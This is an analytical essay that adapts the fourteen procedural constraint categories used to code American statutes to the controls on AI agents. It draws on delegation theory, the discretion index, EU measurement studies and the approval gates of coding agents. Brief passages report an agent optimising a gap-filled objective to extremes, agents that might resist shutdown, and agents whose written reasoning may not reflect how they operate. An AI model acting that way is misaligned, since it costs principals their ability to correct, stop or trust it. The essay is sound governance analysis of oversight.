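# Coding the controls on AI agents with the constraint categories used for statutes

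## Why principals attach procedures to delegated authority

Legislatures often leave part of a policy for an executive agency to work out, but rarely without conditions. A law may require the agency to report to Congress, consult another department, hold hearings or keep its spending under a fixed sum. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) measures how much freedom American laws give to agencies, partly by recording which of fourteen kinds of procedural condition each law contains. Companies and individuals now give authority to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools, for example to send messages, change files or make payments. This authority also comes with conditions, and the list made for statutes might serve to record them. That depends first on why anyone attaches procedures to delegated authority, and on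 whether those reasons still hold when the delegate is software.

A hypothetical furniture maker sets up an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads e-mailed invoices, compares each one with the purchase order, writes to the supplier when something does not match, and sends the payment from the firm's account. The firm is the principal, meaning the person or body that gives the agent authority and on whose behalf it acts. The deployment is the agent as the firm has set it up, with its model, instructions, tools, permissions and controls. Similarly, in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Congress left it to the Secretary of Labor to decide how much benzene, a carcinogenic solvent, workplace air may contain. Here Congress is the principal, the Secretary is the delegate, and the statute is the counterpart of the deployment.

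Delegation means handing over authority to decide or act. Discretion is the room a delegate has to choose outcomes that its principal has not settled. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that if the Act had fixed benzene at one part per million, the Secretary would have had little choice but to apply that figure, and the courts would have overturned any other. The furniture maker could be just as specific and order the agent to pay one named invoice today. The instruction "Pay what we owe, on time" leaves far more open, such as whether a delivery with two chairs missing counts as a delivery, or which of two bills to pay first in a month when money is short. A procedural constraint leaves such questions to the delegate but governs how, when or with whose consent it may settle them. For example, the agent may have to get a manager's approval for any payment above a set sum.

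### Drift, and the price of preventing it

Political scientists call the basic problem bureaucratic drift, which is an agency's ability to enact policies other than the ones the coalition behind the law preferred. Epstein and O'Halloran explain it with a diagram in which the favourite policies of the House, the Senate and the President form the corners of a triangle. Inside the triangle, any change of policy that pleases one of them displeases another. The three agree on a policy X and leave its execution to an agency whose own favourite, A, lies outside the triangle. The agency then moves policy to X′, the point of the triangle nearest to A. X′ stands because all three must agree to overturn it, and at least one of them is better off leaving it alone.

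Congress can shorten the distance by writing a limit into the law. In Epstein and O'Halloran's example, farm price supports must lie between sixty and ninety percent of parity, a benchmark price for farm goods. The agency can still move policy towards the one it prefers, but only as far as the limit, so the result stays much closer to X.

Principals leave delegates some discretion because delegates usually know more than principals do, and limits tight enough to prevent all drift would stop delegates from using that knowledge. In a simplified textbook model, the right decision s varies from case to case with variance σ². The delegate can see s, while the principal knows only the average. A principal who decides alone picks the average every time, for an expected squared error of σ². A delegate whose preference differs from the principal's by a fixed amount b picks s + b, for a squared error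 of b². The principal therefore does better by delegating when the error from the delegate's bias, b², is smaller than the error from the principal's own ignorance, σ². *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI systems that support managers' decisions, cites the economist Dessein for a similar condition, that delegation is efficient only if the two parties' preferences are close enough.

Epstein and O'Halloran similarly expected Congress to give more authority to a President of its own party (a small b) and in complicated fields (a large σ²). Airline safety is their example of an easy case for delegation, because it needs technical expertise, Congress and the executive both want fewer accidents, and failures are easy to see. Tax is the opposite case. Legislators greatly value the power to grant a particular industry a tax break, so Congress writes tax law in detail despite the labour.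 They liken the choice between delegating and writing detailed law to a firm's choice between buying a part and making it.

The furniture maker faces the same choice on a small scale. A rule against paying any invoice that differs from the purchase order by even a cent would prevent most overpayments. It would also hold up every honest bill with a revised freight charge, and office staff would have to clear those bills by hand, which is the work the firm wanted to avoid.

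The agency can keep X′ because three bodies must agree to undo it, whereas a firm with one owner can change its agent's instructions the same afternoon. Drift still occurs in the firm because the owner does not notice it, or notices only after the money has left. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that we lack the data to intervene before it is complete. For a payment agent, this problem is more relevant than deadlock, and it makes the timing of a control matter more than it does for the agency.

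### Cases that nobody foresaw

The principal often does not know which limits to write, as it did in the cases so far. Economists who study contracts observe that the parties cannot list every contingency in advance, so much depends on who has the right to decide cases the contract does not cover. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on this work on incomplete contracts by Grossman, Hart and Moore, and concludes that these residual rights of control, together with adaptation after the fact, govern outcomes.

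Kolt makes the point for AI agents with a hypothetical instruction to turn a hundred thousand dollars into a million on a retail web platform in a few months. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the customers or the permissible ways of marketing, so the agent has to fill these in. A longer instruction would still have gaps, and they can be worse when the agent is a capable optimiser than when it is a clerk. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that if you leave something you care about out of an objective, the system will often push it to an extreme. An agent whose only instruction is to minimise late-payment charges might pay everything on receipt and empty the account.

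The common law of agency, the judge-made rules about people who act for others, deals with gaps in a principal's instructions partly by requiring the agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to go back and ask. It also imposes a general duty of loyalty, so the principal need not write out every prohibition. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) questions whether an AI agent can rely on this background. Human delegates pick up the deeper reasons for a task through socialisation and conversation, but on this view the principal must make those reasons explicit for an AI agent beforehand, in a form that can be inspected later.

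The best argument for procedure as such is that a principal can set one without knowing the right answer in advance. The furniture maker cannot foresee that a supplier will announce new bank details on the day a large bill falls due, but it can require that someone telephone the supplier before any person or software pays into a new account. That rule applies whether or not the particular change is honest.

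### Inspection and complaint

Epstein and O'Halloran divide the legislature's controls against drift into those set in advance and those that are ongoing. Controls set in advance are part of the agency's design. They include the reports and consultations it owes, the standards it must consider, the department that houses it, and how far down political appointments reach. Ongoing controls are the institutions that check the agency as it works, such as congressional oversight and judicial review. The two categories overlap somewhat, since a duty to report is in the statute from the first day but applies for years afterwards.

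Legislators have little time for ongoing monitoring. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, asked how a Congress that knows less than its agencies could control them, and distinguished two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, the principal looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give four examples: reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, the principal sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies, and acts when they complain. The affected groups know the subject well and do most of the work of finding problems.

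The furniture maker can use both methods. Its bookkeeper can check thirty payments a month against the orders, and its suppliers can call when something is wrong. Complaints will reliably reveal an unpaid bill, because the supplier misses the money. They are much worse at revealing a bill paid twice, and a fraudster whose false invoice was paid will never complain. Because complaints reveal only the errors that hurt someone who can both notice and report them, a payment agent's largest losses may be ones that nobody reports.

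When a principal never punishes or blocks an agent, it is hard to tell whether the principal has control. Epstein and O'Halloran recount an argument by Weingast and Moran that a Congress which never punishes an agency may have no influence over it, or may have so much that the agency never steps out of line. The two cases look the same from outside. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe how this ambiguity divided scholars. Some assumed that expert bureaucrats would systematically mislead legislators, and concluded that to delegate is to abdicate. Others pointed to the amount of oversight and assumed that it was enough. Similarly, a firm whose approval step has not stopped a payment all year cannot tell from theory whether the step has no influence or so much that no improper payments are attempted.

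### From agencies to AI agents

Kolt, a law professor, has given the fullest account of AI agents in these terms, using both the economic theory and the common law of agency. He uses the law only as an analytical framework; the standard American restatement of agency law holds that a computer program cannot currently be an agent in the legal sense. He argues that the gap in knowledge begins before the principal deploys the agent, when nobody can say how well a general assistant will manage a specialised business task, and that it remains afterwards, because goals that are hard to turn into a metric beforehand are also hard to check when the work is finished.

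The sources are cautious about whether an AI agent's interests differ from its principal's. In 2025, Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that agents pursue anything like self-interest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) holds that most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda but may still behave in undesirable ways because of faulty alignment, and it expects this to change once agents act for many different parties. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* replaces the idea of a conflict of interest with misalignment and behavioural drift. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), part of the divergence arises outside the agent's dispositions, because the principal cannot state its objective completely and the agent takes in material the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page, and acts on information the principal would have rejected.

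The cause of drift hardly matters to the argument. In the simplification above, b can come from a careless instruction or a misleading PDF as well as from ambition. But the principal knows less about b when the agent is an AI. Congress can guess an administration's leanings from its party, while the furniture maker has no comparable way to predict which way its agent will err, and the direction may change from day to day.

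Principals have traditionally relied on rewards, monitoring and sanctions, and Kolt thinks all three fit AI agents badly. A bonus does not motivate a system that has no use for money, and designing it to seek money would create the very conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus does not fix. Fines and damage to reputation work no better. Monitoring is still possible, but the agents' speed and scale make it difficult, and it is somewhat circular to ask people to supervise a system bought because it outperforms people.

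*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a similar conclusion using the economics of the firm. Jensen and Meckling, who gave agency theory its standard form in 1976, divided the costs of delegation into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of its own conduct ("bonding"), and the loss that remains after both. The paper argues that the principal of an AI agent can rely only on human review and constraints built into the agent, and that each expansion of the agent's authority lowers the cost of review and raises the remaining loss. If that is right, principals must rely more on procedure to control an AI agent than to control a department, where pay, promotion and professional pride also influence conduct.

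Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, comes closest to the comparison with statutes. He discusses only the use of AI systems to help govern AI, for instance by proposing risk thresholds or allocating safety-testing effort, but his central lesson from administrative law applies more widely. Procedure can partly make up for an overseer's lack of understanding. A judge who cannot tell whether an agency chose the right safety standard can still check that it gave its reasons and considered the whole record. Congress must also supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and Caputo suggests that AI systems be given similar guidance, stated limits and a duty to explain their decisions.

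Caputo is particularly hopeful about requirements to give reasons. Courts insist on an agency's true reasons and reject justifications made up afterwards. He thinks that research into the inner workings of models, along with monitoring of their written reasoning, could offer a better guarantee of true reasons than any court gets from officials. Kolt notes that the written reasoning may not reflect how the agent operates. Until someone can verify that it does, a requirement that an AI agent explain itself deserves less credit than the same requirement in a statute.

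### Where the comparison is weak

Agencies are staffed by people with careers, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes officials who read rules expansively and demand more than the law requires because they fear headlines and personal blame. A reporting duty influences such officials even before anyone reads their reports. It has no comparable effect on the invoice agent, because a log entry doesn't threaten it. But the log takes almost no effort to produce, and Kolt counts automatic, detailed records among the real advantages of AI agents. The main limit is the number of people available to read them.

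Courts also enforce statutes. A Secretary who ignored an explicit limit would lose in court, but no court enforces a sentence in an agent's instructions. If the furniture maker wants its payment limit to hold whatever the agent does, it needs an enforced control, one that software or another party applies, such as a bank that rejects larger transfers. A limit that exists only as text for the agent to follow is an instructed control, and the law of statutes has no close equivalent. Hearings and comment periods bring in people whom a rule will affect, but a private firm's payment agent has no comparable public, only suppliers and perhaps an auditor.

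The principal has powers over an AI agent that Congress lacks over a department. It can run a hundred copies of the agent, but then a fault in reading bank details appears in all of them. It can also replace the model overnight. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) stresses that an AI agent is not fixed at the moment of delegation, so a control the firm tested in March may govern a rather different agent in June. An agent may also pass work to other agents, so the same paper argues that a sub-agent should never receive more authority than the agent that appoints it.

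It can also stop the agent at once. I would not lean on that too heavily, and neither do the sources.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, checked the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory against the use of AI in public administration and found that dependency was one difficulty. Once an AI system has replaced the staff who did the work, lost skills and sunk costs make it hard to take the authority back. They add that the principal seldom dictates the terms, since it buys from vendors and works with standard tools. Kolt mentions agents in high-stakes settings, where stopping is itself expensive, and agents that might resist being shut down. The furniture maker has a simpler problem, which is that switching the agent off does not reverse the transfers it has already made.

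Theory of this kind can explain why a category of constraint belongs on the list. Approval before payment addresses irrevocable action, a spending limit bounds the drift, and a route for complaints uses what suppliers know. Where the explanation depends on careers, courts or a public, there is also reason to suspect that the category will be less effective for an AI agent. But the triangle, the comparison of b² with σ² and the law of agency cannot establish whether a manager's approval above 5,000 euros prevents more loss than a monthly check of thirty payments, or by how much. To find out, someone has to count how often the manager refuses, what the bookkeeper finds, and how many bad payments fall below the threshold.

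## What the hand coding of statutes counted and found

Epstein and O'Halloran took their counts from the text of 257 American laws, so the study measures what a principal wrote down when it delegated. Their data do not cover how often Congress later blocked a regulation or what audits found. A furniture maker could make the same kind of count for its payment agent on the first day, before there are any payments to inspect.

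### The laws and the people who read them

The sample starts with a list of important laws that the political scientist David Mayhew compiled to show that Congress passes about as many of them when the parties share control of government as when one party has all of it. Mayhew first took the laws in the year-end round-ups of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, then added laws that historians and other observers later judged to be of lasting importance. His list had 267 laws from 1947 to 1990. Epstein and O'Halloran added the important laws of the 1991–1992 Congress and removed treaties, constitutional amendments and laws with inadequate summaries, which left 257.

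The coders, the researchers who recorded each law's features, worked from summaries instead of the statutes themselves. Congressional Quarterly, a publisher that reports on Congress, summarizes each law by listing its major provisions. Laws in the sample have an average of 45 major provisions, with a range from 1 to 674.

In *Coding Rules for Discretion*, an appendix to their book *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) explain how to count provisions when the layout of a summary is unclear. A new paragraph normally counts as one provision. A sub-point counts separately if it adds new substantive authority, but not if it only elaborates on the paragraph above it. A paragraph followed by a list counts as one provision when the list just spells out the main point.

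These rules determine the denominator of every figure that follows, and anyone who codes an AI agent will need similar ones. Instead of provisions, they would count capability items, each being one thing a deployment lets the agent do. One firm might list "handle supplier e-mail" as a single item, while another lists reading, sending and deleting mail separately, and the same agent would then get different scores. The rule about sub-points suggests that deleting mail should be a separate item because it is a new power, but that reading mail from German suppliers should not, because it is only a case of reading mail.

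Under the coding rules, a provision delegates if it gives another governmental body authority to move policy away from the status quo. This includes new programmes with some discretionary powers, grants whose size or recipients the agency chooses, extensions of authority that would otherwise have lapsed, and the rights to issue subpoenas, bring lawsuits, grant waivers and sign contracts. A provision that only tells an agency to carry out a decision Congress has already made does not count. By the same test, the furniture maker's order to pay one named invoice would not be delegation, but "Pay what we owe, on time" would.

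In general, two researchers coded each data set independently, a third checked their work, and the authors checked each law again at the end. *Data and Postwar Trends* (1999), the chapter of the book that introduces the index, says that the measure still depends to some extent on individual judgment. The checks also could not catch constraints missing from the summaries. If the editors at Congressional Quarterly left out a minor consultation duty, the law was scored as if it had none, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high. Coding an AI agent from its vendor's product page without checking its configuration would tend to undercount constraints for the same reason.

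### Fourteen yes-or-no questions

Epstein and O'Halloran drew their fourteen categories of procedural constraints from the literature on congressional oversight and the laws in the sample. For each category, coders answered a yes-or-no question about every law, with yes meaning that the law contained at least one instance.

| Constraint category | Question the coders asked | Share of laws |
|---|---|---|
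| Rulemaking requirements | Must the agency make rules or decide cases in a certain manner, beyond what the Administrative Procedure Act requires? | 79% |
| Reporting requirements | Does the law impose specific reporting duties on the agency's rulemaking? | 55% |
| Time limits | Does any of the delegated authority expire after a fixed period? | 50% |
| Spending limits | Does the law set a maximum, as a figure or a formula, on what the agency can allocate to an activity? | 50% |
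| Exemptions | Is any group, product or interest exempt from part of the regulation for a given period? | 46% |
| Appointment power limits | Does the law restrict executive appointments beyond the usual need for the Senate's advice and consent? | 32% |
| Consultation requirements | Must the agency consult some other actor, public or private, before its final action? | 29% |
| Appeals procedures | Does the law give a party harmed by the agency's action a way to appeal? | 26% |
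| Compensations | Does any group, industry or state receive specific compensation, such as more time to adjust or a concession for its costs? | 16% |
| Legislative veto | Can Congress by itself annul an agency regulation after the fact? | 13% |
| Legislative action required | Must Congress approve the agency's decision before it takes effect? | 12% |
| Public hearings | Does the law explicitly require public hearings? | 12% |
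| Executive action required | Must another agency or the President approve the decision before it takes effect? | 11% |
| Direct oversight | Does the law set out a procedure for someone outside the agency to review its activities, such as an audit by the General Accounting Office? | 7% |

The shares add up to about 4.4, so an average law contains four or five of the fourteen categories. Congress usually told agencies how to proceed and often required them to report, but it seldom required anyone to approve the result. Only about one law in nine made an agency's decision wait for another part of the executive, and about one in eight made it wait for Congress. The legislative veto was about as rare, even though Congress could use it for most of the period, until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1983.

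Some low figures may understate how tightly agencies were controlled, because some questions covered only what a law added to arrangements that already applied to every agency. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets default procedures for making federal rules, and the coders recorded only requirements that go beyond it. They likewise left out the Senate's ordinary power to confirm appointments. Direct oversight was probably more common than its 7 percent figure suggests, since congressional committees can question an agency whether or not the law mentions oversight. No general statute of this kind covers AI agents, though a vendor may build in default limits for every customer. Coders would have to decide whether to count those limits for each deployment or treat them as a baseline and count only what is added.

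Exemptions and compensations are the least obvious constraints on the list, because both are concessions to the groups an agency regulates. They still constrain the agency, because Congress rather than the agency decides whether small farms must comply this year or what a hard-hit industry should receive.

A yes also doesn't show how strict a constraint is. A spending limit gets the same yes whether it is tight or so high that no agency would reach it, and authority that expires after one year counts the same as authority that expires after ten. Someone coding the payment agent this way would record a cap of 500 euros and a cap of five million identically.

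### From the counts to an index

The calculation has three steps. The delegation ratio, r, is the number of major provisions that delegate authority divided by the number of all major provisions. The constraint ratio, f, is the number of constraint categories present at least once divided by fourteen. The discretion index, d, then combines them:

d = r − (r × f) = r(1 − f)

The index starts with the share of the law that delegates a decision and subtracts one fourteenth of that share for each constraint category present. All fourteen categories have the same weight, although Epstein and O'Halloran also tested equal weighting with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which categories tend to occur together.

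The Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which put the results of an international round of trade talks into American law, has 59 major provisions. Of these, 24 delegate authority, so r is 24/59, or about 0.41. The act contains seven of the fourteen constraint categories, so f is 0.5. The index therefore subtracts half of r for constraints, which leaves d at about 0.20.

Subtracting f from r would give this law −0.09, and a negative amount of discretion has no meaning. The average delegation ratio in the sample is 28.4 percent and the average constraint ratio is 31.0 percent, so even a law with average values would score below zero. The two ratios are also in different units, since r is a share of provisions and f is a share of a checklist. Epstein and O'Halloran solve both problems by multiplying f by r before they subtract. The constraints can then never remove more authority than the law delegated,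 and d always falls between zero and one.

In the budget act of 1990, r is 0.16 and twelve of the fourteen categories are present, the most for any law in the sample. Its discretion index is 0.16 × 2/14, or about 0.023, roughly a ninth of the trade act's. If the budget act had contained seven categories, as the trade act did, its index would have been 0.08. The extra procedures therefore account for more than half of the ratio between the two laws, and the smaller delegation accounts for the rest.

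Multiplication adds assumptions. A law that delegates in every provision but contains one weak instance of each category has a discretion index of zero, the same as a law that delegates nothing, although an agency under the first law might have plenty of room to act in practice. The formula also treats each constraint as if it covered all the delegated authority, even when it applies to a single provision. In r, the power to set a national pollution standard and the power to issue a subpoena each count as one, despite their difference in importance.

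Different combinations of r and f can also produce the same index. For example, d is 0.18 both when r = 0.2 and f = 0.1 and when r = 0.6 and f = 0.7. The first combination could describe an agent that does little, and the second an agent with wide authority and ten kinds of control. Anyone who wants to know what would happen if the controls failed needs to see r and f separately.

### What the 257 laws looked like

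Mean discretion across the sample is 0.18. Only nine laws score above 0.5, and 25 delegate nothing. The scores are low mainly because the laws delegate little, rather than because of procedural constraints. Even before constraints are subtracted, only 31 of the 257 laws delegate in half or more of their provisions.

Some of the 25 laws with no delegation left little to delegate. One made Martin Luther King's birthday a public holiday and another admitted Alaska to the Union. Others are long and technical. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 has 71 major provisions and the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 has 80, and none of these provisions gives the executive a choice. The 25 also include increases in social security benefits and the minimum wage. Epstein and O'Halloran use these cases against the view that Congress delegates to avoid hard decisions, because taxes and wages are among the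 most contentious policy issues.

Laws on health research, pollution, defence and foreign aid are prominent at the high end. The Health Research Facilities Amendments of 1965 score 0.93, the result when every provision delegates and one constraint category is present. Two laws score 1.00: a 1961 appropriation for an inter-American aid programme and the 1969 amendments to military conscription. Extreme scores for short laws call for some caution, because a law with one major provision can only have a delegation ratio of zero or one. An AI agent with two or three capability items would have the same problem.

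Laws that delegate more also tend to constrain more, but the correlation between the two ratios is only 0.255, so the amount of delegation accounts for less than 7 percent of the variation in constraints. If the ratios were uncorrelated, mean discretion would be 0.284 × 0.690, or 0.196, slightly above the actual mean of 0.183. Part of the correlation may be trivial, because a law that delegates nothing, such as one that creates a holiday, has nothing to constrain.

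To test the theory behind the index, Epstein and O'Halloran ran regressions, which estimate how d changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. Divided government, in which the President's party does not control both chambers of Congress, is associated with 0.04 less discretion, about a fifth of the mean of 0.18. Discretion rises with the complexity of the subject, which they measured by the number of hearings the responsible committees hold, the number of oversight hearings, and the range of agencies and subjects under a committee. It is also higher when the committee that reported the law is out of step with its party. They interpret this as Congress preferring the executive to an unrepresentative committee. A typical difference in each of these factors changes the index by about 0.02.

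These results are the best reason to think the index measures something real. If coders had filled in the fourteen categories at random, the index would not fall when the principal and the delegate belong to different parties. But the results only test the index as a whole. A fall of 0.04 could come from fewer delegating provisions or from more procedures, and the result would look the same if half the categories had no effect on any agency.

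Average discretion peaked in the 1960s and then declined. The delegation ratio stayed fairly constant while constraints increased, which Epstein and O'Halloran attribute to the growth of government. They argue that Congress had more to oversee but no more legislators to do it, so it brought in interest groups, courts and other parts of the executive to help. That explanation is plausible, but longer documents also tend to score higher on this kind of checklist, whatever their drafters intended. European researchers have since measured how large that effect can be.

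### Kinds of control and uses of control

The political scientist Fabio Franchino adapted the method to European Union law with a list of twelve categories. EU laws normally leave their execution to the European Commission, the Union's executive body, or to the authorities of the member states, so each law gets one score for the constraints on the Commission and another for those on national authorities. In *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2023) revisited that work and a later data set by Migliorati to ask whether the number of categories present is a good measure of how tightly legislators meant to bind the executive.

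An early regulation illustrates the problem. It banned carriers from charging different rates for the same goods according to their country of origin or destination, and it required a transport document with each consignment from July 1961. The Commission could postpone that date only after consulting the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and could penalize carriers only after consulting the member states concerned. A coder who records only whether a law requires consultation would code these two duties the same as one. If the legislators had dropped the second duty, the Commission could have fined carriers without consulting anyone, and the law's constraint ratio would have been the same.

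The alternative measure, constraint frequency, is the total number of times a law uses constraints of any kind, divided by the number of its major provisions. Franchino and colleagues associate the two measures with two views of what legislators do. On the "toolbox" view, legislators choose from a fixed set of instruments, and each one they choose applies to the whole law. On the "design" view, they attach as many or as few constraints as they like to each power they grant.

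For some laws the two measures give opposite impressions:

| EU law | Constraint categories present | Constraint ratio (out of 12) | Constraint frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2013/36, on the supervision of banks | 7 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Regulation setting up a fund for infrastructure investment | 7 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Directives on the activities of nurses and midwives | 1 | 0.08 | 0.36–0.38 |

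Directive 2013/36 constrains the national authorities 22 times in 551 provisions. It has the widest variety of constraints of any law in the data, but their frequency is below average. The directives on nurses and midwives show the reverse pattern. They are short and full of detailed rules, such as the minimum years of schooling and hours of training that other member states must recognise, and these rules all count as rulemaking requirements.

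These are extreme cases, but the two measures often disagree. For constraints on national authorities, their correlation is 0.44 and they give the same value in only 16 percent of laws. They agree better for the Commission, with a correlation of 0.70 and the same value in 41 percent of laws. When they differ, the constraint ratio is usually higher. The gap tends to be larger in laws with more provisions, with a correlation of 0.66 for national authorities and 0.59 for the Commission.

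The reason is mostly arithmetic. A long law has more places where a hearing or a spending limit might turn up, and each new category adds a twelfth, or 0.08, whatever the law's length. One more constraint in a law of 551 provisions adds less than 0.002 to the frequency. If a coder wrongly ticks a category, that also adds 0.08, while wrongly counting one use changes the frequency by less than that in the 92 percent of laws with more than twelve provisions. If American laws also grew longer after the war, that could explain some of the increase in constraints that Epstein and O'Halloran found.

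Franchino and colleagues conclude that frequency is the more valid measure of what legislators intended. Their argument is persuasive for repeated constraints on separate powers, but less so for the denominator. Constraint frequency is the number of constraints divided by the number of major provisions, including those that delegate nothing. If only thirty of the 551 provisions in the banking directive left the national authorities a real choice, 22 constraints would be a lot, and the frequency of 0.04 would be misleadingly low. The measure may also count some limits twice. In the nurses' directives, a rule that fixes the hours of training settles a question of policy, so a coder would already have not counted it as delegation. Counting it as a constraint too would subtract the same limit again.

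### Which controls coders can recognise

The same paper reports on an attempt to automate the coding, and the results show how much the categories depend on expert reading. In 2020 Anastasopoulos and Bertelli used the provisions Franchino had coded by hand to train sixteen classifiers, programs that estimate from the words of a provision whether it contains a given constraint. Five performed well, three were middling and eight were poor. The classifier for public hearings found every provision the human coder had marked, and about seven in ten of its flags were correct. Legislators write about hearings in much the same words each time, and those words rarely appear in other constraints.

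The European list has separate categories for cases where another executive body must act and cases where it may, but the two kinds of provision are worded so similarly that a classifier can easily confuse them. Franchino and colleagues suggest merging the two categories, which would change the constraint ratio but not the frequency.

That merger could hide an important difference for an AI agent. "The manager must approve payments" and "the manager may stop payments" are worded almost alike, but when the manager is on holiday, payments are held under the first rule and go through under the second. Instructions to agents also lack the standard phrasing of EU law, so both human and automated coders will probably find them harder to code.

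A second confusion is over who is constrained. A 1962 regulation requires the Commission to decide after consulting a national authority and, two paragraphs later, requires member states to act after consulting the Commission. A program that looks mainly at word frequencies will struggle to tell these apart, so Franchino and colleagues built a system that analyses the grammar of each sentence to identify who must do what. It tracked the yearly rises and falls in the hand-coded frequencies fairly well, especially for the Commission, but it found too many constraints, and its results for the member states diverged from the human coding after 2005.

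### Constraints on a whole law and on single provisions

Counting uses still understates constraints that apply to a whole law. For example, a single clause may end all the authority a law grants after seven years. In a law of 551 provisions, that clause would add almost nothing to the constraint frequency, although it may be the strongest control the legislators have.

*Measuring actual discretion of the European Commission* (Gastinger and Heldt 2022) separates "universal" constraints, which affect an act of delegation as a whole, from "specific" ones, which are tied to the provisions that delegate particular powers. Franchino and colleagues explain the distinction with a 2014 regulation on development aid. The regulation expires in 2020, and because this applies to the whole regulation, it only needs to be recorded once. The regulation also lets the European Parliament and the Council revoke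 the Commission's power to adopt further rules in four areas of cooperation. Here the number of uses matters, because the Commission would have more freedom if they could revoke that power in only two of those areas.

The distinction carries over to AI agents without much change. Suppose that the payment agent has ten capability items, four of which let it spend money, and that the furniture maker sets two controls. It sets a monthly maximum on all spending, which covers all four items, and requires a manager's approval for any payment to a new bank account, which covers one of them. Both controls belong to categories on the list, so the constraint ratio is 2/14, or 0.14. The constraint frequency is 2/10 if the coder counts each control once, but 5/10 if the coder counts it once for every item it covers. This difference comes entirely from the counting rule, so a coding sheet for agents needs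 to record which items each control covers as well as whether the control exists.

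## Agent controls that require consent or procedure before an action

Five of the fourteen categories apply before an agency's decision takes effect. Two require someone's approval, and the other three require consultation, a public hearing or a set procedure for making rules. Coding a deployment in the same way requires reading its configuration together with the developer's documentation, which explains what each setting does. The table's questions about laws come from Epstein and O'Halloran, slightly shortened, and its questions about deployments are new proposals.

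| Category | Question about a law | Proposed question about a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative action required | Must Congress approve the agency's decision before it takes effect? | Does at least one kind of action take effect only after the human principal consents to it? |
| Executive action required | Must another agency or the President approve the decision first? | Does at least one kind of action take effect only after someone else consents, such as another employee, another agent or an automated reviewer? |
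| Consultation requirements | Must the agency consult another actor before its final action? | Must the agent get someone else's advice before at least one kind of action, while remaining free to disregard it? |
| Public hearings | Does the law explicitly require public hearings? | Must people whom an action will affect, other than the principal, receive notice and a chance to object before it takes effect? |
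| Rulemaking requirements | Must the agency make rules or decide cases in a certain manner, beyond the Administrative Procedure Act? | Must the agent follow a set step, such as a test or a dry run, that it could otherwise skip? |

Each question is about a duty, so an agent that asks for permission without being required to does not count as a yes. The duty can be an enforced control or an instructed one, and the coder should note which.

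*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) already covers some of the reading for thirty widely used agents. It records 45 pieces of information about each, including its approval requirements, as of the end of 2025. Kolt is a co-author. Seven of the co-authors filled in the entries, each taking certain questions rather than certain agents, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers, only four of whom sent substantive comments, and did not test how the agents behave.

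Like the summaries used for statutes, the Index misses controls that nobody documented. But it uses "None found" where there was no information and "None" only where a feature was confirmed to be absent. A coding sheet for agents should copy this distinction. If the sheet offered only yes and no, a coder would record an undocumented control as absent.

Most of the examples below come from the documentation of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Both agents are unusually well documented, and Claude Code was the only agent in the Index with public information on all eight safety questions.

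### Approval by the principal

Claude Code's Manual mode has an approval gate. When the model proposes an action, such as a command that installs a program, the software around the model compares the action with rules the user has set in advance. If no rule allows or forbids the action, the software pauses, shows it to the user, and carries it out only if the user accepts. Anthropic applies this procedure to most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so a deployment in Manual mode is coded yes for this category.

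A consent requirement works as a gate if the action stays blocked when nobody answers. When Claude Code runs unattended in Manual mode, it refuses every action that needs approval unless the user has supplied a rule or program that grants it. Even in a more permissive mode, a command to delete the user's home folder brings up a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers in time.

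Claude Code has a mode that comes close to requiring consent, in which it edits files without asking and the user reviews the changes afterwards. The user can undo all the edits, but each took effect without consent. The coder should therefore answer no for file editing in this mode, even though some other actions still bring up a prompt.

Approval requirements differ by type of agent. Staufer and colleagues found three developer tools that require confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents, which operate websites for the user, require it only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Perplexity's Comet, another browser agent, acts without approval once the user gives it a task. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically when a record changes can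 run without it. A coder who looked only at the default would therefore record an approval requirement even for Breeze agents that run without one.

A yes also doesn't show how much a person approves. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, sets out four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, only significant steps such as any payment, only critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, or nothing. The first three levels all get a yes, so the furniture maker would get the same code whether its manager approved every payment or only those above 5,000 euros.

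IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, because people cannot practically oversee everything agents do continuously at scale. It also advises organisations to audit whether approvals remain effective, for example by tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. The framework is only guidance, so a firm's statement that it follows the framework does not show that its agent has an approval gate.

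### Approval by another agent or employee

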